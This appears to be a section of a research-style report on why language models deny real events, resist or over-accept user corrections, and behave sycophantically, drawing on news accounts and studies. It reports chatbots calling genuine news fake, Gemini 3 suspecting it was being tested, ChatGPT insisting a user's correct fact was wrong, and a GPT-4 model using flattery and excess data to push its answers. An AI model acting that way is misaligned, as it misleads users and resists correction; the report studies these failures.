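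Articles that courts seldom cite are the most likely to be missing. If an index contains a random share *p* of all the citations in court decisions, and courts have cited an article *k* times, the probability that the article appears in the index is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The small index held about 0.14% as many citations as the large one. At that rate, an article with 5,000 citations is almost certain to appear in the small index, one with 1,000 has a 75% chance, and one with 100 has a 13% chance. A checker that treats a missing article as an invented one will therefore make most of its mistakes on little-cited law. The pattern should be similar for court cases, although Ovcharov tested only statutes.

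Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, guarded against treating missing evidence as disproof when they checked encyclopedia articles that models had written from memory. Another model judged each claim as supported, refuted, or having insufficient evidence. Its instructions said, "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence". The judge could mark a claim as refuted only if the source contained a statement that contradicted the claim.

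When the judge compared articles by GPT-5-mini with Wikipedia, it marked 68.4% of the claims as supported, 1.2% as refuted and 30.5% as having insufficient evidence. Without the rule, a judge that treated missing evidence as contradiction would have marked nearly a third of the claims as false. Even with the rule, the judge sometimes marked a claim as refuted on the grounds that the source did not mention it. A program changed these verdicts to "insufficient", which affected 2.3% of the claims first marked as refuted.

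Liu and colleagues found the same mistake in legal citation checkers. Their test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not match to a case. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 more often searched elsewhere, confirming 40 of the citations and leaving 33 undecided.

The rule in *LLMpedia* is too strict when the records searched are nearly complete, because failing to find a case in them is good evidence that it doesn't exist. Suppose 90% of the citations in a brief are real and the database contains no false ones. If the database covers 85% of real cases, a citation missing from it still has a 57% chance of being real. If the database covers 99.9% of them, the chance is about 1%.

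In *Mata*, the failed searches were strong evidence that *Varghese* did not exist, because it was supposed to be a published decision of a federal appeals court and Avianca's lawyers had looked for it in Westlaw. A failed search for an unpublished order in a free database would have been much weaker evidence. Coverage also varies by country. Canada's free database, CanLII, is generally complete for decisions after 2001, and a Canadian tribunal has remarked that a simple search there is enough to check whether a case exists.

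A search can also produce direct evidence against a citation. The docket numbers in LoDuca's filing belonged to other cases, which a gap in a database could not explain. Statute citations can be checked in a similar way because articles are numbered in sequence. Ovcharov's large index flagged only four citations, and two of them were clearly invented, since they were to article 393 of a code that ends at 193 and article 1522 of a code that ends at 1308.

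The third was a real article of the Labour Code that no court decision in the index had cited. The fourth, article 261 of the same code, has a number within the code's range but is missing from every edition in the register. Ukraine may have repealed it, in which case the model cited outdated law, or the model may have made it up. Ovcharov could not determine which.

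## Why does a model deny an event that took place?

A chatbot can deny a real event that is newer than its training data, much as checkers with incomplete records rejected real citations. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Hours later, Brian Barrett, executive editor of WIRED magazine, asked several chatbots about it, and two told him it hadn't happened.

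### The day of Maduro's capture

ChatGPT's answer began "That didn't happen" and continued, "The United States has not invaded Venezuela, and Nicolás Maduro has not been captured." Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, replied that credible reporting did not support the question's premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), a CJR article by Columbia University's journalism research centre, the Tow Center, quotes both answers. Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the same mistake.

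Both wrong answers also offered reasons why someone might believe the capture had happened. ChatGPT listed sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and people mistaking sanctions or rhetoric for military action. Perplexity suggested misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Neither chatbot had evidence of what Barrett had read. A user who had seen accurate news could conclude from these answers that it was false. The reply "I have no information about this" would not have had that effect.

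ChatGPT's answer would have been correct a week earlier. People ask chatbots about invasions and arrests that never happened, and a model that accepted every premise would spread rumours. But a model that relies on its weights alone cannot always distinguish a false rumour from a true report that postdates its training cutoff.

Other users had similar experiences. *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), an article in the Spanish newspaper Levante-EMV, reported that ChatGPT denied the attack for most of the day. Users on several forums said chatbots also dismissed news reports and screenshots as fake. About 24 hours after the raid, the newspaper found that the answers had changed. These are users' accounts, not a controlled test, so they don't show how often chatbots denied the attack.

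### Cutoff or missing search?

WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because a model's knowledge ends at its training cutoff. The version of ChatGPT that Barrett used had a cutoff of September 2024, about fifteen months before the raid.

The Tow Center disagreed. It asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The Tow Center argued that if the cutoff were the limit, the answers would have stayed out of date. It concluded that the problem was ChatGPT's inconsistency about when to search.

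Chatbots with web search don't use it for every question, because a search takes time and computing power. An automatic routing system decides whether to search based on the question's wording and context. Companies don't disclose how their routing works. If the system wrongly judges that the model can answer a question about this morning's news from its training, the model never sees the reports.

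Perplexity's explanation also suggests that routing was involved. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center takes this to mean that the question received less computing power, so the answer may have relied on old data. The phrase "as of late 2025" fits that interpretation because it suggests that Perplexity's information was at most a few months old.

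The Tow Center's retest shows that search could overcome the cutoff, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT failed to use search on 3 January. By 5 January there were many more articles to find, and OpenAI may have changed something. Marcus, a critic of language models whom WIRED had quoted, tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading about the failure and got no such error. He inferred that OpenAI had already patched the problem, but the only evidence he offered was the changed answer. Levante-EMV reported denials for most of the day, which would fit either a patch that reached users slowly or routing that varied between users.

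Republic World (2026), an Indian news site, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok the same questions and reported on 5 January that most of them had answered accurately. A better test would send one chatbot the same question a hundred times within an hour and record whether it searched before each answer. If it denied the event only in runs without a search, that would show that its denials result from not searching.

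The two explanations are compatible. The weights contained nothing about the raid because of the cutoff, and the chatbot didn't retrieve the information because no search ran. WIRED and the Tow Center disagree mainly about responsibility, although a predictable error can also be a defect. WIRED advised readers to remember that chatbots' information may be out of date. The Tow Center replied that users can't see how a system routes their question, and that a company that advertises live search has sold a defective product if the search doesn't run.

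Neither explanation accounts for why ChatGPT wrote "That didn't happen". A model with no data on the event and no search could have answered that it knew of no such event. A full explanation also has to cover how a model treats claims it cannot check.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Some evidence comes from Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access and told the model that the year was 2025. It rejected this and suggested that he was trying to trick it. When he gave it articles and images, it argued that they were fake. It claimed that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated and pointed to small details in search thumbnails as giveaways.

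Karpathy then noticed that he had not switched on the Google Search tool. Once he did, the model found the date itself and, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, apologised for its earlier behaviour. Karpathy thought he might have had an early version with an outdated system prompt, so the released product may have behaved differently.

Users of the released model saw milder signs of the same problem in its reasoning traces, the text a model produces before its final answer. Gemini's interface shows a lightly summarised version of these traces. One user, who writes a newsletter on AI, asked Gemini to edit an issue about recent events. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. The trace described the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date", but the model returned its edits without mentioning any doubt.

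Another user published traces from February 2026, when the model could search:

| Request | What the trace said about the situation |
|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | News from 2026 about a second Trump term suggested "alternate reality or satire" |
| An account of the vice president hosting *The Charlie Kirk Show* | The search results were "almost certainly simulated", and the prompt might be a test |
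| The most surprising events of 2026 so far | The request might call for predictions, or the setting might be fictional |

Gemini correctly answered the first question, naming Pete Hegseth, and the user reported that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end. Search therefore seems to have corrected the answers more reliably than it removed the doubt. A model that treats "What has happened this year?" as a request for a forecast could still describe scheduled events as if they had taken place.

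Users and commentators proposed three explanations for this behaviour, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The best-supported explanation is old training data. Digital Watch reports that Gemini 3's pretraining data ran only through 2024, and Karpathy's conversation with the model changed as soon as it could search. Old data explains why a model wouldn't know about 2025, but not why it would call a user's evidence forged.

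The second explanation is that the model expected a test. One trace supports this directly, because in it the model wrote that the prompt might be testing how it handles information from the future. When a user gave Gemini 3 an ordinary coding task and asked how likely it was to be in an evaluation, its estimates ranged from 10% to 65%. The user speculated that Google had trained the model so heavily on test-like tasks that it came to treat everything as a test. Nobody outside Google has checked that idea by training a model differently.

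The third explanation is training against trickery. Attackers sometimes hide instructions in a web page or document to make a model misbehave, and developers train models to resist them. A commentator wondered whether such training could make a model wary of any surprising document. Gemini's accusations of trickery fit this explanation, but they fit the second just as well, and no experiment distinguishes between the two.

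Users published the traces because they were strange, so the traces don't show how often the doubts arise. A trace is also text that the model generates, and it may not reflect what determined the answer.

A simple calculation shows how suspicion can block evidence that would otherwise be convincing. Suppose a model gives an event a 1 in 1,000 chance of having happened, and treats a news article about it as 20 times more likely to exist if the event is real. By Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by the strength of the evidence, one article raises the probability only to about 2%. Three independent articles raise it to about 89%, because the odds grow by a factor of 20 × 20 × 20. But if the model assumes that one person forged all three, they count as a single piece of evidence, and the probability stays at about 2%. (A language model doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, and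 the numbers are illustrative.)

This could explain why search made a difference when Karpathy's growing pile of articles did not. He had supplied the articles himself, whereas the search results didn't come from him. Even so, search didn't remove all suspicion. In the February traces, the model sometimes treated the search results as part of a simulation too.

Gemini 3 was also unusually likely to give a wrong answer rather than decline to answer. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis, it answered wrongly in 88% of the cases where it didn't give the right answer, and declined in the rest. The figure was 51% for GPT-5.1 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. A model that rarely declines is more likely to make a confident claim about an unfamiliar event, including that it never happened.

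### How models answer about events after their cutoff

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) built *LLMLagBench* mainly to find where each model's training data really end, but they also measured how often models abstain when asked about events they can't know about. They grouped about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 by topic and used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions. They kept 1,713 that nobody could reliably have answered before the event, such as who had died in a particular shooting. That left about seven questions for each week.

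Each model answered without search, with instructions to keep the answer short and to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one. Its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions.

The researchers sorted the scores by event date and used an algorithm to find the points where a model's average suddenly changed. A sharp drop suggests that the training data thin out or stop there. The table shows how often some of the models refused or evaded questions about events after their last such point.

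| Model | Last change detected | Refusals after that date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2024 | 99% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok 4 | January 2025 | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | January 2024 | 13% |

All of these models lacked data on most of the later events, yet some nearly always declined to answer and others nearly always answered. A training cutoff therefore doesn't force a model to give a false answer. Pęzik and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to post-training.

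Their comparison of two related models also supports this. Mistral Small 3.2 declined nearly every question about 2025 and attempted only 15, all of which it got wrong. A version of the same model with further training declined less often. It earned full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff and scored zero on 81%.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that smaller models are more prone to inventing answers about recent events. Within the Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS families, the smaller model refused less often. But Ministral 8B, which is also small, refused 92% of the time after its last change, so size is at most part of the explanation.

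Models' answers about their own cutoffs were also unreliable. When asked, GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, but OpenAI's stated date was July 2024, and the test found a drop in September 2023. Users therefore can't reliably tell whether an event falls after a model's cutoff by asking the model.

The refusal rates don't show how often models deny events, because an answer that isn't a refusal may be a lucky guess, a wrong name or an outdated fact, and only some of the wrong answers deny that the event happened. In the paper's one example of a denial, a model asked when the boxer George Foreman died could reply that he was still alive as of 2025, although he had died that March. Pęzik and colleagues mention this as a problem for their scoring, because the judging model might give such a plausible answer high marks.

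The prompt also gave the models the option to say "I don't know". A chatbot user who asks why US forces captured Maduro doesn't offer that option and assumes the event happened. Models may refuse less often in that setting, even those near the top of the table.

The chance of a false denial can be written as a product of three parts. Let *s* be the chance that the chatbot searches and finds good reports, *a* the chance that it abstains if it doesn't, and *d* the chance that it denies the event if it neither finds reports nor abstains. If good reports always lead to a correct answer, the chance of a false denial for an event after the cutoff is

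(1 − *s*)(1 − *a*)*d*

With *s* = 0.8, *a* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.5, this comes to 7%. Raising *a* to 0.95 reduces it to 0.5%, and raising *s* to 0.98 instead reduces it to 0.7%. These values are illustrative, but they show that a developer can prevent most false denials either by making searches more reliable or by training the model to admit what it doesn't know.

### When early reports conflict

Search can also fail to help because the first reports of an event disagree. After the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, some answers from Perplexity, Grok and Google's AI denied the shooting and some named the wrong suspect, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination*. The OECD entry lists a press report headlined "From 'Still Alive' To 'Satirical'". The entry's summary is AI-generated and includes no investigation of the cause. The chatbots may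 have missed the news or found posts that contradicted it.

Meta gave a fuller account of an earlier case. After a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump on 13 July 2024, its assistant, Meta AI, sometimes refused to discuss the attempt and sometimes claimed it had not happened. Kaplan (2024), then Meta's vice president for global policy, denied in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* that political bias was the cause.

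Meta deliberately programmed the assistant to give a generic reply to questions about the attempt instead of answering them, so that it would not spread false information, Kaplan explained in a statement quoted by Futurism. He was cautious because such events bring "an enormous amount of confusion, conflicting information or outright conspiracy theories" (The National, 2024). Meta later updated the assistant and conceded that it should have done so sooner.

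Meta said the denials were not deliberate. MSPowerUser's *Meta AI says Trump's attempted assassination didn't happen. Then, it blames hallucination* reports that Kaplan attributed them to hallucination and outdated data. Meta had an obvious interest in ruling out bias, and nobody outside the company could check its explanation. Still, the case shows that a chatbot can refuse to discuss an event for one reason and deny it for another.

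### Models that must not discuss an event

Some models avoid certain events permanently because of political restrictions, unlike Meta's temporary silence. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Chinese rules that require companies to filter content and penalise those that don't. Chinese models restrict subjects including Tibet, Xinjiang and the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The paper distinguishes "hard" censorship, in which a model refuses outright, from "soft" censorship, in which it evades the question.

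*R1dacted* (2025) shows two forms this takes in R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, R1 replied that it could not answer. It responded to a question about the history behind Taiwan's independence movement by giving the Chinese government's position on Taiwan instead. In both examples, it skipped the reasoning it normally writes before an answer.

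A company can impose such limits through a filter on its servers that blocks questions or answers, or through training that changes the model itself. In R1, the behaviour appears across languages and carries over to smaller models trained on its output. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* interprets this as evidence that training is at least partly responsible. If so, someone who runs the model on their own computer would avoid the company's filter but still encounter the restriction.

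A model may refuse in this way even when it has the relevant knowledge. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese-developed models refused requests to help organise people much more often than requests to express a political view, even when the proposed activity was lawful, nonviolent and supportive of the government. The researchers then asked the same models, in Chinese, only to classify the requests. The three models that completed the task recognised that political criticism did not call for collective action 95.2% of the time. The models could thus draw this distinction, but their refusals did not consistently follow it.

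However, a refusal can also reflect a lack of information. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) measured how often models refused questions about political figures. Two Russian chatbots, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often when asked in Russian. But the count also included some answers in which a model only stated that it had no information about the person.

These two measurements count refusals on political requests and political figures, so they don't show how often a censored model states that a forbidden event never took place. Users can tell from a flat refusal that the subject is restricted, but they may not be able to tell from a false denial, or from an official version of history given in place of an answer.

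### How to tell the causes apart

One denial can have several causes, so the useful question is what would change the answer.

| Possible cause | A change that would test it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Ask a model with a later cutoff, with search off | Strong for recent events |
| No search | Ask the same model again with search on | Karpathy's conversation and the Tow Center's retest |
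| The event seems implausible | Compare surprising events with routine ones from the same week | Gemini's traces, but no controlled comparison |
| Suspicion of the user | Let the search tool fetch an article that the model rejected when the user pasted it | Karpathy's conversation |
| Imposed silence | Ask for related facts, or run the model without the company's filter | Meta's own statement and tests of Chinese models |

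A model can also deny an older, little-known event because it lacks data about it, and the event's date then doesn't trigger the routing system to search.

Implausibility and suspicion of the user are the hardest causes to separate, because a surprising claim invites both. Neither may have been involved in Maduro's case. ChatGPT's weights encoded him as president, and "That didn't happen" is a common reply to a claim that contradicts what the text so far implies. The users' screenshots are better evidence of suspicion, since they added reports of the raid to the context and the chatbots still called them fake. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces one long argument of this kind.

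An experiment could test whether a model denies an event because it seems implausible or because of the source of the report. The model would see each article twice, once as text the user pasted and once as a search result. Half the articles would cover surprising events and half routine ones, all from after the model's training cutoff. If the model rejected the surprising events in both formats, implausibility would be the better explanation. If it mainly rejected the pasted articles, whatever their subject, the source would matter more. The experiment would also need convincing articles about events that never happened, to identify a model that accepts every article.

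## What happens when the user says the answer is wrong?

In April 2026, the writer Abe Gurko asked ChatGPT to edit an article that mentioned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City. ChatGPT told him that the mayor was Eric Adams. Gurko replied that Mamdani had taken office on 1 January, but ChatGPT repeated its answer and suggested that he check his sources before it eventually conceded. Gurko described the argument in a Substack post, *ChatGPT Tried To Gaslight Me and Flamed Out* (2026). When he showed ChatGPT the finished text, it replied that Adams was still the mayor and that Gurko could not publish the post as written.

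This is one user's report, and Gurko quotes only a few of ChatGPT's replies. He doesn't say whether he pasted the finished article into the same conversation. If he started a new one, the concession was probably no longer in the context, and the argument had not changed the model's weights. He also writes that in two years of use, ChatGPT had until then always corrected itself when it was wrong. A reader who tried the same thing got the same wrong answer, then a right one after telling ChatGPT to search.

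### What a bare objection is worth

Gurko gave ChatGPT only his word, without any documents. An unsupported objection is still evidence that an answer is wrong, because people object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot's answers are right 80% of the time, and a well-informed user objects to 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. After this user objects, the chance that the answer is right falls from 80% to 25%. If a careless user objects to 30% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones, it falls only to 67%. The chatbot should reconsider its answer in both cases but usually abandon it only in the first, though it can seldom tell which kind of user it has.

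### Hiding a model's own answer from it

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) told models exactly how reliable a second opinion was, which let the researchers compare each model's reaction with the ideal one.

The main experiment used two-option questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The researchers recorded the model's choice and calculated its confidence from the scores it gave the two answer tokens, after adjusting those scores so that confidence matched accuracy more closely.

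They then gave the model the question again, with an opinion that supposedly came from another language model. The second prompt varied in three ways:

- it either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx";
- the other model agreed, disagreed or had its answer blanked out;
- the prompt gave the other model's accuracy as 50%, 60% and so on up to 100%.

The other model did not exist, so the researchers could combine these conditions freely, and they used 36 combinations. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in each combination. Most of the other models tested answered 500, and OpenAI's o1-preview answered 150.

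Replacing the first answer with "xx" shows how much seeing that answer affects whether the model keeps it. Unlike a person, who remembers a choice they have just made, a language model has no record of its choice outside the context. Everything else is the same, so if the model changes its answer less often when it can see the first one, seeing it must be the cause.

The table shows how often each model switched when the other model disagreed, averaged over the stated accuracies.

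| Model | Switched, first answer hidden | Switched, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

Three of the four models were much less likely to change their answers when they could see them. For GPT-4o, seeing its answer made little difference when the other model disagreed, but a large difference when there was no other opinion. In that case, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden and 0.7% when they were shown. The 35.2% reflects randomness in token selection and the model's sensitivity to small changes in the prompt.

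Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for this attachment. One was that the model copied whatever answer it saw. They asked it an easy question, which was to pick the even number out of two, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer, so it was not just copying.

Another possible explanation for the attachment to the first answer was that text in the context has more influence than facts stored in the weights. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the first answer were both in the context. The attachment remained about as strong.

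In the third experiment, the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different language model. The switching rate was then 31.3% with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it shown. Seeing the answer thus made the model more likely to keep it only when the prompt presented it as the model's own.

### Too much weight on disagreement

The experiment also found the opposite fault. Let *p* be the model's confidence in its first answer and *q* the stated accuracy of the other model. If the other model disagrees, Bayes' rule gives the confidence that the first answer should still have:

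*p*′ = *p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*]

A model that is 90% sure and hears disagreement from a source that is right 70% of the time should still be about 79% sure. With two options, it should switch only if the other source is more reliable than its own first answer.

Gemma 3 12B changed its answer far too readily when it couldn't see its first answer. The table shows how confident it had to be in its answer to keep it at least half the time, and how confident an ideal reasoner would have to be.

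| Stated accuracy of the other model | Confidence an ideal reasoner needs to keep its answer | Confidence at which Gemma kept its answer half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The top row is the most striking because the source is right only half the time on a two-option question, no better than a coin toss. The prompt even labeled 50% as random chance. The model should have ignored the disagreement, but it usually changed its answer unless its confidence was above 77%.

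Disagreement with a hidden first answer moved Gemma 3 12B's confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, while agreement moved it only 1.1 times as far as the rule allows. The ratios for disagreement were 3.4 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.4 for GPT-4o, and both models also reacted almost correctly to agreement. OpenAI did not provide the scores needed to calculate o1-preview's confidence.

### How a model can be both stubborn and easily shaken

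These two faults can exist in one model because they act on its confidence in opposite directions. A simple way to see this is to write confidence as log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so that separate influences add up:

final log-odds = initial log-odds + *b* − *k* × ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))

Here *b* is the boost a model gets from seeing its own answer, and *k* is the weight it puts on disagreement. An ideal reasoner has *b* = 0 and *k* = 1. Suppose a model has *b* = 1.5 and *k* = 2.5, starts with 75% confidence, and receives disagreement from a source that is right 70% of the time.

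| | Confidence with no other opinion | Confidence after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 75% | 56% |
| Model, first answer hidden | 75% | 27% |
| Model, first answer shown | 93% | 62% |

The formula and its values are illustrative, but Kumaran and colleagues fitted a regression with similar components. They trained it on four-option factual questions, and it also predicted the model's behaviour on school maths problems.

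In an ordinary chat, the first answer is visible, so both effects operate at once, and their balance differs between models. They nearly cancelled out in Gemma 3 12B, which was overconfident by about 9 percentage points on average after disagreement. GPT-4o was underconfident by 25 points in the same situation, because disagreement outweighed the boost from seeing its own answer.

GPT-4o abandoned many right answers because it switched so readily. It was right about 78% of the time at first, so a model that always disagreed with it would have been wrong about as often. GPT-4o switched in 83.8% of these trials, so even if it switched every time it was wrong, it must also have abandoned at least roughly four in five of its right answers. Some of this switching was reasonable, because the prompts in one-sixth of the trials falsely described the other source as always right, and a model that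 accepts that claim should defer.

A user's objection differs from this setup because it comes from a person, who rarely gives an accuracy rate and may be angry, as Gurko was. The answers in the experiment were also single choices, whereas a chatbot may have written several paragraphs defending its view, and the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues found could then make it less likely to change its answer. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether their account extends to free-form conversations, and the models they tested are now at least a year old. The experiment is better evidence for the two opposing effects than for how often a current chatbot will change its answer when a user objects.

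### When correct feedback is not enough

A model that gives up a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem and told them after every wrong attempt that they had made a mistake. The models were three versions of Llama and two of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of which reasoned at length before answering. The problems included competition maths, trivia, science questions and long multiplication.

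In the main test, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback with access to the correct answer, the tested model's earlier attempts and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. It could explain the mistake, but a filter removed the final answer from the feedback. Every model stopped improving before it reached the accuracy it would have had if it had used all the feedback. Most of the gains came in the first two to four attempts. On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, even the best models finished 15% to 25% below that accuracy.

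Although the objections in this test were always right, a bare "The answer is wrong!" helped much less than a more detailed explanation. Llama 4 Maverick solved about 47% of the AIME problems after bare objections and 73% with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations. On a set of hard science questions, explanations raised its accuracy from about 86% to 96.5%.

Some models also returned to answers they had already been told were wrong. On multiple-choice questions, they often chose the same one or two options for several rounds. A model that never repeated a rejected option would get any four-option question right by the fourth attempt, even by guessing.

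Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the problems that the two Claude versions never solved. It attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the task, to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. For trivia questions the share was about 72%, and most of the rest involved poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's labels in a sample.

The researchers looked for several possible causes and found no support for them:

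- Confidence. On five-digit multiplication, models that gave their first output a higher average probability were neither better nor worse at reaching the right answer.
- Familiarity. Llama 3.3 showed no consistent difference between trivia about subjects with many Wikipedia views and subjects with few.
- Complexity. The number of reasoning steps a problem needed had little connection with resistance to feedback.
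- Particular questions. Different models got stuck on different ones, so the questions themselves were not the whole explanation.

Making the models' choices more random barely helped. Accuracy improved when the researchers also generated 25 answers at a time and discarded any already rejected in the feedback, but it still fell short of the ceiling. They concluded that the cause was unknown.

The result on confidence seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that confident models change their answers less often, but the two teams measured different things. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence in a single choice and whether the model changed it. Jiang and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in an output and checked whether the model eventually got the answer right. An unsure model may change its answer easily and still end up with another wrong one.

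"Resistance" may also be too strong a word for factual questions. If a model doesn't have a judge's name in its weights, a hint that she was appointed in 1982 may not help it name her, and the filter kept the feedback from supplying the missing fact. Gurko did supply the missing fact, so ChatGPT's failure to accept his correction is a clearer case of resistance.

A newer study, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), is more encouraging about feedback. It tested how well a large and a small model improved faulty answers with and without feedback on what was wrong. It used 2,000 answers with deliberately introduced faults and 1,000 from more natural data.

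| Model and type of answer | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, introduced faults | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Small model, introduced faults | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Large model, natural data | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, natural data | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped in every case, and it helped the small model most. This is compatible with the results of *Feedback Friction*, which focuses on problems that remained unsolved after repeated feedback. Even in the newer study, the small model failed to fix almost half of the natural answers after feedback. A user who points out a mistake should therefore expect an improvement but still check the new answer.

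### Agreeing with a mistaken user

A chatbot that accepts feedback too readily when the user is wrong is being sycophantic. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential, although they did not test this. They also argue that sycophancy alone can't explain their results, because a sycophantic model would give too much weight to agreement as well as disagreement, and would not become less likely to change its answer when shown that answer.

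*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) is a more recent measure of sycophancy. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 2,685 false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The statements came from academic multiple-choice questions with a wrong option filled in. The study tested whether a model corrects an error that the user has included in a request for something else, not whether it abandons an answer after a challenge.

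Each statement appeared in three kinds of prompt. In the first, the user asked directly whether it was true. In the second, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms or resources related to it. In the third, a professor asked for academic papers about it. Gemini 3.5 Flash then labelled the phrases in each reply that corrected or affirmed the statement, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of native speakers.

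The models challenged the false statement in 65.3% of their replies to the student and the professor. Most of the models corrected errors less often in these replies than when asked directly whether the statement was true, so they left many errors uncorrected that they could recognise. The models were also less likely to challenge a statement if the user attributed it to a textbook rather than a friend.

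Many of the corrections were hard to notice. Of all replies to the student and the professor, 29.4% mixed correction with praise or confirmation, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the share was 60.1%. Typically, fewer than half of the replies that challenged a statement plainly called it false, while others called it something like "an oversimplification". Replies averaged almost 47 lines, of which only two or three contained a correction. Most models also tended to put the affirmation before the correction.

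An experiment with 300 paid participants tested whether readers noticed when a chatbot challenged a false statement. The participants, who spoke English, German or Chinese, rated the statement's accuracy, read the chatbot's reply to a student's request, and rated the statement again. The replies contradicted the statement outright, challenged it indirectly, affirmed it before challenging it indirectly, or only affirmed it.

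Among English and German speakers, only outright contradiction reliably made people less inclined to believe the statement. Even then, English speakers judged it inaccurate in only 46.7% of final ratings and German speakers in 43.8%, compared with about 29% for both groups after an indirect challenge. Chinese speakers improved significantly only when the reply affirmed the statement before challenging it indirectly.

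The study has limits that matter for court cases and historical events. The statements covered difficult academic material, and the participants were not real students with an exam to pass. A user may find "that case does not exist" easier to understand than a qualification about sociology. Participants' education also differed between the language groups, so the Chinese result may not be due to language or culture. Still, a count of how often a model corrects users will overstate how useful the model is if many users miss the correction.

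The two Qwen models showed a smaller drop in how often they challenged errors when the prompt changed from a direct question to a request for help. More than 95% of their reasoning traces contained the word "wait", compared with 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers made models begin their replies with "Wait a minute", the models challenged more false statements, though some also began to challenge true ones. This supports the view that models often fail to check a user's claim, even when they could identify it as false.

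### Answering a challenge with more arguments

A chatbot may also respond to an objection by defending its answer at greater length. In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* described a study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they objected, the more the model used persuasive tactics such as flattery. The researchers called this "persuasion bombing".

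*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that a model used by 244 consultants combined appeals to credibility, logic and emotion instead of reconsidering. The consultants had asked it to recommend strategic business decisions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* When they tried to check the recommendations, it sometimes produced large amounts of data and analysis they had not requested, which could overwhelm them and lead them to set aside their own judgment.

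In a comment on his website, Stephen Downes points out that the model was OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4. He also questions the researchers' method, which sorted the model's replies into the classical categories of ethos, pathos and logos (appeals to character, emotion and reason). These categories describe the form of an argument, not whether it is sound, so a chatbot that defended a right answer with good reasons would also be using logos.

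Downes doubts that the consultants' task had a correct answer. If it didn't, the study can't show how often GPT-4 defended a mistake. He adds that a model asked to validate its answer will give reasons for it, because that is how people respond to such a request. This is a fair objection to calling every defence manipulative, but it doesn't explain why a model would add flattery or a lot of unrequested data.

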